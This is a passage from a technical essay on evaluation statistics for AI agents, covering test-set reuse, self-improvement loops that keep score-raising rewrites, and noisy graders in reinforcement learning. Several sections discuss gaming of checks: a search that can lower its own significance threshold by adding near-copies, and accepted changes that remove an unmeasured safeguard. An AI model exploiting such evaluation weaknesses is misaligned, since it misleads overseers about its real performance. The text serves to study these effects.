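A team can weaken the protection by opening several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the amount of hidden data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes an attack that exploits the best scores the Ladder publishes, and proposes publishing an estimate from resampled data instead.

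### What reuse did in practice

Ordinary reuse has done much less damage than these attacks. Kaggle competitions are a natural test because participants see a public score on one part of the test data throughout the contest, while a hidden score on another part decides the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in 120 competitions. In 33 of the 34 competitions scored by plain accuracy, the public and hidden scores rose together and stayed close. Among the top 10% of submissions, the public score was sometimes too high, but typically by less than 1 point.

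One explanation, from Blum and Hardt, is that participants who only check whether a new submission scores well above their previous best are in effect following the Ladder's rule themselves.

The Kaggle result is less reassuring for a benchmark of 500 tasks, because the four largest competitions that Roelofs and colleagues examined in detail had between about 3,000 and 530,000 public test items. Two of the exceptions had very little independent data, one with 90 public items and the other with about 4,000 recordings from seven people. ARC Prize, a competition built on abstract visual puzzles, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 hidden tasks by 2024, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026). Its organisers acknowledged the risk of reusing the tasks this way.

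Later evidence is mixed. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found that in about 40% of runs, automatically tuning a learning program's settings ended with settings that did worse on new data than earlier ones had. *On the Limits of Evaluating Embodied Agent Model Generalization Using Validation Sets* (2022) describes an agent that beat the best existing models in the simulated environments its developers had used for tuning, but lost to them in new ones. Its developers suspect that this is common but rarely published, because researchers usually keep changing a model until it does well on the test.

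The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends keeping several test sets, using a fresh one for each round of comparisons and then using the old one for development. Each comparison is less precise because it uses fewer tasks. If the company divided 2,000 tasks among four rounds, each round would again have only 500.

### Training on the test tasks

Training on the test tasks themselves ought to produce the most inflated scores of all. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, tried this with reinforcement learning on three mathematics benchmarks and one of medical exam questions. For each benchmark they trained one copy of a small language model on the official training questions and another on the test questions, and then scored both on the test questions. They call the relative difference the Oracle Performance Gap:

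$$\text{OPG} = \frac{\text{score after training on test} - \text{score after training on train}}{\text{score after training on test}}$$

The gap was close to zero, ranging from −0.8% to 1.1% across two model sizes and four benchmarks. The largest gap came from the smaller model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where the copy trained on the test questions scored 87.98% and the other copy scored 87.04%. The gap stayed small with another training algorithm, another model family and other subjects.

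On some benchmarks, training improved scores too little for a large gap to appear. On the competition problems in MATH, the smaller model gained only about 2.4 points, whether it trained on the training questions or the test questions. The medical questions are stronger evidence because the larger model improved much more, from 52.2% to 75.2% with the training questions and to 75.6% with the test questions.

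Chen and colleagues contrast this with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given answers, and report gaps of 5% to 36%. The contrast is weaker than it looks, because in seven of the eight cases fine-tuning on the test questions left the model no better than before any training. The reported gaps are also between a model trained on the test questions and one trained on worked solutions to the training questions. Against a model trained on plain answers, the gaps would be 57% to 81%.

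Chen and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks can no longer measure further progress in reinforcement learning. A more favourable reading of the near-zero gap is that the models learned skills that carry over to similar questions instead of memorising answers. Either way, a good score on unseen questions of the same kind is weak evidence of how the model will do on different ones.

To test that directly, Chen and colleagues trained models of two sizes on 2,000 similar mathematics problems. The larger model gained 7.25 points on the remaining problems most similar to the training set and lost 2.5 points on the least similar. Each group had only 80 problems, so the loss amounts to two problems, but the gains shrank steadily for both model sizes as similarity decreased.

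The experiments didn't include coding. If the same pattern holds there, the company could train an agent on half of its 500 tasks and find no drop in score on the other half, even if the agent had become worse at other kinds of repair. To detect this, some of the hidden tasks need to come from different projects and involve different kinds of faults.

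## Letting an agent keep the changes that score better

An agent can improve, or get worse, without any training of its underlying model. It proposes a change to its own instructions, tools or program, scores the changed version on a selection set, and uses the score to decide whether to keep the change. Most such systems keep every change that raises the score, a rule called greedy acceptance. The agent then starts the next round from the version it kept.

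The company could let its agent rewrite its own instructions this way, using the 500 tasks to judge every rewrite. The winner's curse then applies in every round. This process differs from a one-off choice among 16 finished agents because many of the rewrites may make the agent worse, and each winner's score becomes the one that the next rewrites must beat.

### One decision

In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Litao Hu and Yutong Tang model a single round. A language model writes several rewrites of the current instruction. The measured gain of rewrite *k*, which is its score on the selection set minus the current version's score, is

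$$\hat{\Delta}_k = \Delta_k + c + \eta_k$$

Here Δ<sub>*k*</sub> is the true gain of rewrite *k*. The error *c* is the same for every rewrite in the round, because all of them are compared with the same current version on the same questions. If those questions happen to suit the current version, every rewrite looks worse than it is. The error η<sub>*k*</sub> is separate for each rewrite. The shared error can't change which rewrite scores highest, but it can change whether that rewrite scores above the current version. In Hu and Tang's experiments, roughly half of the error variance was shared.

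If all the errors are separate and follow normal distributions, the best rule for a single round is to accept the top rewrite only when its measured gain exceeds

$$\tau^* = -\frac{\mu e^2}{s^2}$$

Here, μ is the average true gain of a proposed rewrite, which is negative when most rewrites do harm. The standard deviation of the true gains is *s* (earlier, *s* was the spread of scores), and the standard deviation of the measurement error is *e*. The threshold rises when proposals are worse on average or the scores are noisier, and it falls when the true gains vary more. Greedy acceptance sets the threshold at zero, which is best only if the average rewrite is harmless.

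For a small model on one task, Hu and Tang estimated μ at −9.4 points and *s* at 7.1 points for rewrites after the first round. Suppose the current instruction gets 8 of 16 questions right and a rewrite gets 10, a measured gain of 12.5 points. Only questions on which the two get different verdicts contribute to the error. If that happens on about 15% of questions, *e*² is about 0.15/16, so *e* is about 9.7 points and the threshold is

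$$\frac{9.4 \times 9.7^2}{7.1^2} \approx 17.5 \text{ points}$$

The loop should reject the rewrite. Shrinkage leads to the same decision: reliability is 0.35, so the expected true gain is −9.4 + 0.35 × (12.5 + 9.4), or about −1.7 points. With more questions, the same measured gain would justify accepting:

| Questions | Best threshold (points) | Threshold of a 5% significance test (points) | Expected true gain when the measured gain is 12.5 points |
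|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 17.5 | 15.9 | −1.7 |
| 64 | 4.4 | 8.0 | +5.5 |
| 256 | 1.1 | 4.0 | +10.2 |

For every number of questions, the best threshold is about three more correct answers than the current version gets. A significance test sets the threshold at a fixed multiple of *e* and ignores μ and *s*. In this example, it is slightly too lenient with 16 questions and much too strict with 256.

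### When most changes do harm

Hu and Tang ran such loops with open models from the Qwen family, mostly with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. The same model usually wrote the instruction and followed it. The tasks were sorting questions by expected answer type (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages by intent (Banking77) and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). Each run started from one sentence, such as "Classify the question." In each round, the model received the current instruction and four mistakes made with it, then rewrote the instruction four ways. Each task had 600 held-out questions.

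In exploratory runs, Hu and Tang also scored every rewrite on the 600 questions. The first rewrites often helped, especially on TREC. After that, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the current version, depending on the model and task, and the average rewrite lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 13.5 points. Using a stronger model to write the instructions changed these figures little.

Greedy acceptance can then lower true quality step by step. Suppose every rewrite is truly 10 points worse than the current version and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 10 points. A single rewrite appears better 16% of the time. With four rewrites and separate errors, at least one appears better in half of the rounds. If the loop draws new questions for each round, the agent loses 5 points per round on average, although the log records only gains. The loss grows with more rewrites per round and shrinks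 with more questions. This is the regressional form of Goodhart's law, which is normally the mildest. It does more damage here because the current version is better than the rewrites, so each mistaken replacement lowers true quality.

Hu and Tang then wrote down five hypotheses and a plan before starting a larger study, which used new held-out questions and eight runs of each kind. The table shows the results for greedy acceptance, in percentage points. The last two columns give the final version's score on the selection set minus its held-out accuracy.

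| Model and task | Held-out gain, 16 questions | Held-out gain, 256 questions | Excess of final score, 16 questions | Excess of final score, 256 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 24.2 | 17.3 | 1.4 |
| 7B, TREC | 14.0 | 20.4 | 16.6 | 1.3 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | −0.5 | 13.2 | 2.7 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | 3.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 |

The final score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 questions and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. A larger selection set also produced better agents on TREC, but on GSM8K the difference of 1.6 points was well within the margin of error. On Banking77, scores in loops with 16 questions rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy barely changed.

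A newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, showed the same pattern when it started from an instruction that was already good. Over eight runs on TREC with 16 questions, it appeared to gain 14.8 points. Its held-out accuracy changed by −1.5 points, which is indistinguishable from no change.

A larger selection set requires more scored answers per candidate, so a fixed number of answers allows less search. Hu and Tang measured this trade-off with GEPA, a program that improves instructions by having a language model study their failures. With a limit of 2,250 scored answers on TREC, GEPA produced a pool of 91 candidates when it used 16 selection questions and 9 when it used 256. The held-out gains were almost equal, at 18.5 and 19.0 points, but the gains measured on the selection questions were 45.0 and 17.0 points. The small set did no measurable harm to the agent, but it overstated the agent's gain by 26.5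 points.

### Why reusing questions makes the loop more cautious

The predicted step-by-step decline did not clearly appear in the larger study. One likely reason is that these loops, like most, used the same questions in every round. A measured gain includes the rewrite's error minus the current version's error. Suppose the current version won partly by luck, so its score is 12 points too high. A rewrite that is equally good but doesn't share that luck will score 12 points lower on average. Greedy acceptance then behaves like a rule with a threshold of about 12 points, which blocks harmful rewrites but may also block real improvements. Hu and Tang call this lock-in.

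Their data fit the idea. For changes accepted in the first round with 16 questions, the measured gain exceeded the held-out gain by 9.1 points on average, and the model predicted 9.0. For changes that replaced an earlier winner, the model predicted 9.7 points but the excess was only 5.2. In one small comparison on TREC, with three runs each, drawing 64 new questions every round raised the number of accepted changes from 16 to 33. The share that did harm rose from 25% to 39%, and the final held-out gain fell from 21.3 points to 14.4. That comparison is too small to establish lock-in as the cause, and the effect would be weaker if rewrites inherit the current version's luck.

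### Stricter rules over a whole run

A stricter acceptance rule improves a single decision on new questions. With 16 questions, the average greedy decision in Hu and Tang's exploratory data lowered held-out accuracy by 0.47 points. A rule based on the threshold above, with μ and *s* taken from a pilot run, raised it by 0.28 points, mainly because it accepted a change in 8% of decisions instead of 44%. More than half of the changes it accepted were still harmful.

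Over whole runs the advantage disappeared. In the larger study with 16 questions, the pilot-based rule ended 2.1 points below greedy acceptance, with a 95% interval from 4.3 points below to 0.1 above. Choosing a rewrite on half of the questions and confirming it on the other half ended 1.6 points below, also within the margin of error. McNemar's test, a standard significance test, did much worse on TREC, ending 7.4 points below greedy with the smaller model and 12.3 points below with the larger one. The test counts only questions where the two versions get different verdicts, and at the 5% level it requires at least five wins and no losses. In 16 runs it accepted three changes, while greedy acceptance made 41.

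*PACE* (Shawn, 2026) reports a more favourable result for a strict rule. The method treats each comparison as a series of bets. It starts with a stake of 1 and bets half the current stake on the rewrite at every question where the two versions get different verdicts, so a win multiplies the stake by 1.5 and a loss halves it. The loop accepts the rewrite once the stake reaches 20, which takes at least eight wins. If the rewrite is no better than the current version, the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%, however often the program checks. That limit applies to each rewrite separately, so a run that tests 100 useless rewrites may still accept about five.

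Shawn tested small Qwen models on mathematics problems after planting one harmful instruction that the loop could remove. Greedy acceptance made about three changes per run, and 30% to 42% of them brought no improvement on separate questions. PACE removed the harmful instruction and accepted no other changes. Both methods gave one model the same final accuracy. The other model's accuracy rose by 74 points with PACE and 54 with greedy acceptance, but the greedy results varied so much over five runs that the difference could be due to chance. When no real improvement was available, PACE made fewer than one change per run. Greedy acceptance made 13 to 21, and the weakest model lost 4.9 points.

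These tests suit a strict rule because they offer either one very large improvement or none. When Shawn planted a milder instruction, worth about 18 points, PACE recovered 14 on average and greedy acceptance all 18. On TREC, the useful changes came in several steps, and a strict rule applied to 16 questions missed most of them. Hu and Tang did not include PACE itself in their planned comparison of whole runs. They also found no clear decline like the one Shawn saw in the weakest model.

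*SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence on the other side. Its rule also tests wins against losses, gives losses extra weight and limits the share of previously solved questions that a change may break. The rule had the highest final score in all 20 combinations of four models and five benchmarks, beating greedy acceptance by an average of 8.7 points. On the two benchmarks where it helped most, changes accepted under the greedy rule had broken between 28% and 46% of the previously solved questions, so there was a lot of damage to prevent. However, the table of final scores has no error bars, and the test's guarantee covers one comparison, not a run that reuses its questions.

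In the newest comparison, *TAME* (Hamm and Zhang, 2026), a Qwen model rewrote one instruction for six kinds of arithmetic and geometry problem. Greedy acceptance again raised the average score most, by 44 points, compared with 34 to 40 for four stricter rules. But under the two rules that checked only the average, accuracy on at least one kind of problem fell more than 20 points below its starting level at some stage in 13 of 30 runs. In one run, the average rose from 39% to 61% while geometry fell from 29% to 8%. No drop that large occurred in 30 runs under rules that compared every kind of problem with its starting or best level. All 13 runs had recovered by the end, so testing only the final version would have missed the losses, which matter if the company uses each version as soon as it is accepted.

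Hamm and Zhang also started the loop from a strong instruction, with little left to gain, and drew new questions for every decision. Without a threshold, average accuracy fell by more than 2 points at some stage in 7 of 10 runs. A threshold of one standard error prevented this in all 10 and barely lowered final accuracy. A modest threshold therefore seems most useful late in a run, when few real improvements remain, and when questions are redrawn, so there is no lock-in to block bad changes. No threshold on the score stops a change that truly raises it by removing something the score doesn't measure, such as a spare safeguard, as *Masked Erosion* (So, Liu and Long, 2026) found.

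### A threshold the search can lower

A loop could also compute its threshold from its own results as it goes. Gençay (2026), in *Can a search hold its own bar?*, tried this with language models that searched for trading strategies and tested about 100 of them per search on past prices. The score was the Sharpe ratio, a strategy's average return divided by the standard deviation of its returns. To count as a discovery, a strategy had to beat an estimate of the best score that luck alone would produce:

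$$B = \sqrt{V}\,K(N)$$

*V* is the variance of all the scores so far, and *K*(*N*) approximates the expected maximum of *N* standard normal draws, called *m*(*N*) earlier. *K*(*N*) increases with more attempts because each one is another chance to get a lucky score.

However, an attempt with an average score lowers *V* by more than enough to cancel the rise in *K*(*N*). A score equal to the mean adds nothing to the sum of squared deviations, but the variance divides that sum by a larger number, so the square root of *V* falls by a fraction of about 1/(2*N*). *K*(*N*) grows roughly as √(2 ln *N*), so it rises by a fraction of only 1/(2*N* ln *N*), which is smaller from the third attempt on.

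Suppose a search has tried 30 strategies whose scores have a standard deviation of 0.4, which puts the passing threshold at about 0.83. If the search then tries 30 more strategies that all score close to the average, the threshold falls to about 0.66. A strategy that scored 0.75 would have failed before but now passes, although nothing new is known about it. Gençay calls this variance dilution.

Gençay proposes two defences. The first is to set a minimum for *V* before the search, using earlier data. With the study's minimum of 0.12, the threshold in this example would fall only to 0.81. The second is to let the threshold rise but never fall. When Gençay inserted 30 near-average strategies into recordings of 12 real searches, the unprotected threshold fell by a median of 0.18. With the minimum, the median fall was 0.05.

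It is less clear whether language models exploit this weakness unprompted. When the model proposing strategies could see an unprotected threshold, 69% of its strategies were near-copies of earlier ones, compared with 65% when it could not. With a threshold that could not fall, the share was 64%. The differences are in the direction the theory predicts, but each figure comes from only three searches.

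No strategy passed the final check in 36 of the 37 searches with a threshold, while all 16 searches without a threshold reported a strategy. On later data, none of the selected strategies had a Sharpe ratio clearly different from zero, so the rejections look reasonable. But the intervals were wide, typically about 0.9 either way, and Gençay planted no strategy known to work, so the study can't show how often the threshold would reject a real discovery.

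A correction that the optimiser can influence becomes another target, like the score it was meant to correct. The correction can also fail without manipulation. Hu and Tang tried estimating μ and *s* from the loop's own history, and on TREC with 64 questions this rule ended 6.2 points below greedy acceptance in three exploratory runs. Setting the threshold from separate data avoids both problems. Hiding scores from the optimiser also helps, for the same reason as in the reusable holdout. Hamm and Zhang's guarantee for a reused set of questions holds only if the model proposing changes receives no information from it except whether each change passed.

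### Measuring the gain afterwards

The company can leave the acceptance rule alone and correct what it reports. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for this called SIREN. After the search ends, SIREN fixes the shortlist of candidates and takes a new pool of questions. It repeatedly splits the pool in two, uses one part to weight the candidates and the other to score them, and averages the results. SIREN doesn't change which rewrites the loop keeps, so it doesn't conflict with Hu and Tang's negative result about acceptance rules.

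In tests with 11 models on mathematics and law questions, choosing and scoring the winner on the same questions gave results 1.0 to 3.1 points above the reference value on average, while SIREN stayed within 0.2 points. But the reference value uses SIREN's own weighting, which gives a candidate only about 11% more weight than one scoring 10 points lower. The reference value is therefore close to the shortlist's average. As Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, the gap combines the bias from reusing the questions with a real difference between the best candidate and a typical one. A company that will use only the winner needs an estimate of the winner's own performance.

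Hu and Tang recommend the simpler check of scoring the first and current versions on questions that never influenced the search. In their loops with 16 selection questions, the typical error of the reported gain was 15.5 points. Scoring both versions on 64 unused questions removed the average overstatement and cut the typical error to 5.7 points. This took 128 extra evaluations, a tenth of what the loop used. However, the average true gain was only 6.2 points, so 64 questions are still too few to tell whether a typical run achieved anything.

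The same arithmetic applies to coding agents, though Hu and Tang didn't test them. Suppose the company sets aside 500 unused tasks. The first version solves 300 of them and the current version solves 318, a gain of 3.6 points. If one version passes and the other fails on 15% of the tasks, the standard error is about 1.7 points, and the 95% interval runs from 0.2 to 7.0 points. The company should report that interval next to the gain. If it uses the result to decide what to change next, it needs new tasks for the next check.

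## How much random error a reward tolerates compared with an evaluation

The interval from 0.2 to 7.0 points assumes that the tests judge every patch correctly. Real graders make mistakes, and random mistakes usually do more harm to an evaluation than to a training run. A mistake is random if its probability depends only on whether the output is correct. A grader that makes only random mistakes accepts any wrong output with probability *a*, its false positive rate, and rejects any correct one with probability *b*, its false negative rate.

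### What a noisy grader reports

An agent with a true pass rate of *p* produces a correct output with probability *p*, and the grader accepts it with probability 1 − *b*. The agent produces a wrong output with probability 1 − *p*, and the grader accepts that with probability *a*. The expected score is therefore

$$p(1-b) + (1-p)a = a + Jp, \qquad J = 1 - a - b$$

Statisticians call *J* Youden's index. A perfect grader has a *J* of 1. A grader with a *J* of 0 accepts correct and wrong outputs at the same rate, and one with a *J* below 0 accepts wrong outputs at a higher rate than correct ones.

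The constant *a* raises every agent's score equally, so it doesn't affect comparisons, but *J* shrinks every difference between agents. If the grader errs 10% of the time each way, *J* is 0.8. Agents with true pass rates of 60% and 70% then score 58% and 66%, so the gap falls from 10 points to 8.

To detect a gap that is *J* times as large with the same confidence, the company needs a standard error that is *J* times as large. The standard error falls with the square root of the number of tasks, so the company needs about 1/*J*² times as many tasks, or about 1.6 times as many when *J* is 0.8. The last column of the table also accounts for scores near 50% varying slightly more.

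| False positive rate | False negative rate | *J* | Score of a 60% agent | Score of a 70% agent | Tasks needed, relative to a perfect grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1 | 60% | 70% | 1 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.8 | 58% | 66% | 1.6 |
| 8.5% | 24% | 0.675 | 49% | 56% | 2.4 |
| 30% | 30% | 0.4 | 54% | 58% | 6.8 |
| 40% | 40% | 0.2 | 52% | 54% | 28 |

The third row uses the error rates that Datacurve measured on SWE-Bench Pro. If the company knew *a* and *b*, it could convert a score back into a pass rate by subtracting *a* and dividing by *J*. But dividing by *J* also enlarges the sampling error, so this doesn't reduce the number of tasks it needs.

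Random grading errors also weaken the benefit of testing agents on the same tasks, because the grader's mistakes on one agent's patches are independent of its mistakes on the other's. With a perfect grader, the company needed 4,800 tasks to separate two agents 2 points apart, or 2,400 if the agents shared half of their error variance. With 10% errors each way, it would need about 7,600 tasks, or 5,200 with the same shared variance.

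### Why the average update shrinks by *J*

In the training round described earlier, three of eight attempts passed. If the grader is perfect, those three are correct, and subtracting the group's average reward gives them +0.625 each and the wrong ones −0.375. If the grader instead misgrades 10% of correct attempts and 10% of wrong ones, a correct attempt receives an average reward of 0.9 and a wrong one 0.1, so the group averages 0.4. Subtracting that gives correct attempts +0.5 on average and wrong ones −0.3, which is 0.8 times the original values.

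In general, the average values are

$$\text{correct: } (1-b) - (a + Jp) = J(1-p), \qquad \text{wrong: } a - (a + Jp) = -Jp$$

The false positive rate *a* cancels because it adds the same amount to every attempt's expected reward and to the group average. As long as *J* is positive, the average update points in the same direction as with a perfect grader but is smaller. A single update can still go wrong, for instance by reinforcing a bad patch the grader accepted by chance. But random mistakes don't consistently reward any particular kind of bad patch, so their effects tend to cancel over many updates.

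*Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) proves this result for training that only subtracts the group's average reward. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the most common method, also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Noise usually increases that standard deviation, which shrinks the update further. For a task that the agent solves 2% of the time, 10% errors each way leave about 0.35 of the original update, compared with 0.8 without the division. Noise therefore slows learning most on the hardest tasks.

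### Rate or fate

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, model what such updates do over a whole training run. They treat each task as a multi-armed bandit, the standard model of a gambler choosing among slot machines. Each arm is a recurring way of attempting the task, either correct or wrong, and training moves probability between the arms. With one correct arm and one wrong arm, the pass rate changes at the speed

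$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,[p(1-p)]^2$$

Here η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the noisy rewards. The ratio *J*/σ is the average advantage of a correct output over a wrong one after GRPO's scaling. One factor of *p*(1 − *p*) is there because the agent learns only from comparing correct with wrong attempts. The other reflects the fact that a probability near 0 or 1 barely moves when the model's internal numbers change a little. The outcome depends on the sign of *J*:

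- If *J* is above zero, the pass rate rises toward 100%.
- If *J* is zero, the pass rate has no tendency to rise or fall.
- If *J* is below zero, the pass rate falls toward 0%.

If a grader's *J* is positive, noise slows the agent's learning but doesn't change its final performance. Rad and colleagues estimate that a *J* of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of training steps. Solving their equation shows that the delay depends on how far the training goes. Raising the pass rate from 50% to 90% takes 1.4 times as many steps with 10% errors each way as it would without grading errors, and 1.8 times as many with the SWE-Bench Pro error rates. With 40% errors each way, it takes about 6 times as many steps, whereas an evaluation would need 28 times as many tasks.

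Random grading errors slow training more as the agent's pass rate approaches 100%. Even if the grader rejects just 10% of correct outputs and accepts 10% of incorrect ones, raising the pass rate from 50% to 99% takes 2.3 times as many steps as with a perfect grader. With a perfect grader, the rewards become nearly identical near 100%, and dividing by their small standard deviation enlarges the remaining updates. A grader that still rejects some correct outputs keeps the standard deviation high, so the updates stay smaller.

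The claim about the end point assumes that the errors are random and that *J* stays positive throughout training. The agent must already solve the task occasionally, since training can't reinforce a solution that never appears. Training must also continue for as long as it takes, in steps small enough for the errors to average out, and nothing else may limit the agent's performance.

Many training programs do hold the agent back deliberately. They add a penalty, usually a measure called KL divergence, that grows as the policy moves away from its starting version. This is a form of regularisation, and it makes the end point depend on *J*. In El Mansouri and colleagues' version of the model, training settles at a pass rate *p*\* that satisfies

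$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\,\exp\left(\frac{J}{\beta\sigma}\right)$$

where *p*<sub>0</sub> is the starting pass rate and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose an agent starts at 40% and β is 2. It ends at about 66% with a perfect grader, 60% with 10% errors each way and 45% with 40% errors each way. Longer training doesn't close these gaps, because at the end point the penalty exactly balances the weakened reward.

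### Testing the three regimes

Rad and colleagues tested the model by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open language model, on 10,239 Python problems. They ran unit tests on each attempt, then randomly flipped the verdicts at chosen error rates. Each run had no KL penalty and went through the problems twice, with eight attempts per problem each time, for a total of about 164,000 verdicts. The table gives the average pass rate over five runs on 594 separate problems, measured without the added noise. Before this training, Qwen solved about 12.8% of them.

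| False positive rate | False negative rate | *J* | Pass rate after training | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% | −12.6 |

The direction of change matches the prediction in every row, but the collapse in the last row is much faster than a *J* of −0.1 predicts. Rad and colleagues suspect that the outputs grew so long that the training software cut them off and gave them zero reward, which would lower *J* further. The experiment doesn't test the claim about the end point, because the noisy runs finished below the clean one and Rad and colleagues can't tell whether more training would have closed the gap.

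The two rows with a *J* of 0.3 suggest that false positives do more harm than false negatives. GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards may explain why. When an agent fails most tasks, a grader whose only errors are false negatives gives nearly every attempt zero, so the rewards vary little and the division enlarges the update. For a task that the agent solves 13% of the time, the model's average update is about 2.3 times as large with the false negatives as with the false positives. With groups of eight attempts, the ratio is closer to 1.25 because many groups contain no accepted attempt.

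By the same equation, false negatives would do more harm on tasks that the agent solves more than half the time. Rad and colleagues instead link the result to how quickly errors disappear late in training, but by their own formulas, errors should disappear faster at that stage with the grader that has no false negatives. The evidence is a single difference of 1.4 points, which is too little to establish a general rule.

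### Large errors with small losses

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, found that a model could still learn when many of its rewards were wrong. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems without a KL penalty and reversed the rewards for a random 40% of questions, which gives a *J* of 0.2. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with a peak of 75.85% with correct rewards. When they reversed half of the rewards, so that *J* was zero, training failed.

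Much of that gain may not have required correct verdicts. In another run, Lv and colleagues ignored the answers and rewarded the model for using phrases such as "first, I need to". Accuracy peaked at 70.21%, only 1.8 points below the peak in the run with 40% reversals, then declined as the model reasoned for so long that it ran out of space before answering. Lv and colleagues conclude that Qwen had already learned to reason before this training, and that almost any reward for orderly reasoning elicits that ability. If so, the experiment is a weak test of how well an agent learns something new from a noisy grader.

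In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) found similar tolerance in coding. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems, using the share of unit tests passed as the reward. In the main experiment, they reversed every test result in randomly chosen groups of attempts. Late in training, the average score on 90 separate problems was 0.890 without noise, 0.884 with 20% of groups reversed, 0.870 with 30% and 0.806 with 40%. The 95% interval for the difference at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so a moderate loss remains possible.

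Errors on single attempts did more harm than errors on whole groups. When Plesner and colleagues reversed the results of 10% of individual attempts, the best score was 0.864, compared with 0.891 when they reversed whole groups and 0.900 without noise. Reversing individual test results at the same rate lowered the best score to 0.854. Lv and colleagues had assumed that errors on single attempts would hardly matter.

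The group calculation helps to explain the difference. Suppose all eight attempts are correct. Reversing the whole group gives every attempt the same wrong reward, so the rewards are still equal and the agent doesn't change. Reversing one attempt makes it look worse than the other seven, so the program penalises a correct output. These mistakes cancel on average, but they make each update noisier. The two results for these finer-grained errors come from only two runs each, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

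Plesner and colleagues also point out that part of their reward was never noisy. An output without a code block received a penalty of 0.25 regardless of the test results. The model could therefore keep learning to put its answer in a code block even when half of the groups had reversed results. Some of the apparent tolerance may come from this noise-free part of the reward.

### Why other experiments found large losses

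El Mansouri and colleagues randomly flipped verdicts, independently for each attempt, and final accuracy fell by 0.2 to 30.7 points. The largest loss came with a *J* of only 0.1, but models also differed greatly at the same *J*. The table shows final accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems.

| Model and benchmark | Perfect grader | *J* = 0.7 | *J* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 74.3% | 69.4% | 62.2% |
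| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 65.7% | 59.8% | 50.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MATH | 48.9% | 39.7% | 34.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 52.8% | 51.0% | 52.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 52.2% | 39.5% | 24.9% |

Gupta and Joshi (2026) say in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of grading errors, that these losses are compatible with Rad and colleagues' theory. El Mansouri and colleagues trained for a fixed number of passes through the data, so slower learning meant lower final accuracy. They also used a KL penalty, which lowers the accuracy that training eventually reaches. Rad, Lv, Plesner and their respective colleagues did not use one.

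El Mansouri and colleagues also left out ratio clipping, a cap on how much one batch of attempts can change the probability of an output. When they restored it in a short test, the noisy run improved by about 6 points. Clipping may therefore limit the damage from individual bad updates, which the theory excludes by assuming very small steps.

Tolerance also depends on the model, but no model family is consistently robust. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed 30% of the rewards, although learning should only have slowed at a *J* of 0.4. They attribute the collapse to weaker reasoning ability. But when Plesner and colleagues trained the same model on Python problems with whole-group errors, its best scores stayed between 0.643 and 0.678, against 0.658 without noise. In El Mansouri and colleagues' results, a Llama model lost the least and a Qwen model lost 27 points. Most of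 these comparisons use few runs, and El Mansouri and colleagues' tables have no error bars, so chance may explain some of the differences.

### Random rewards that improved some models

A random reward has a *J* of zero and should teach an agent nothing. But in *Spurious Rewards*, a 2025 experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and the Qwen model's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer mathematics competition.

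*Spurious Rewards* attributes the gains to clipping, which caps how much a word's probability can rise in one batch. Suppose the cap is 20%. A word with a probability of 1% can then reach only 1.2%, but the cap never limits a word at 90%, because a 20% rise would take it above 100%. Even when the rewards are random, this can favour whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often reasons in the style of computer code, which happens to work well on these problems.

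*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already seen the MATH-500 benchmark. Given the first 60% of each problem, the model reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced stable gains. Random rewards left the model at its starting level or improved it slightly and unreliably.

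*Mirage or Method?* (2025) argues that contamination can't be the whole explanation. Random rewards also helped a Llama model on two kinds of logic puzzle, but neither Llama nor Qwen improved on harder ones. On this account, an agent tolerates bad rewards on tasks that suit abilities it already has. Gupta and Joshi consider the dispute unresolved because the experiments differ in their prompts, clipping and models.

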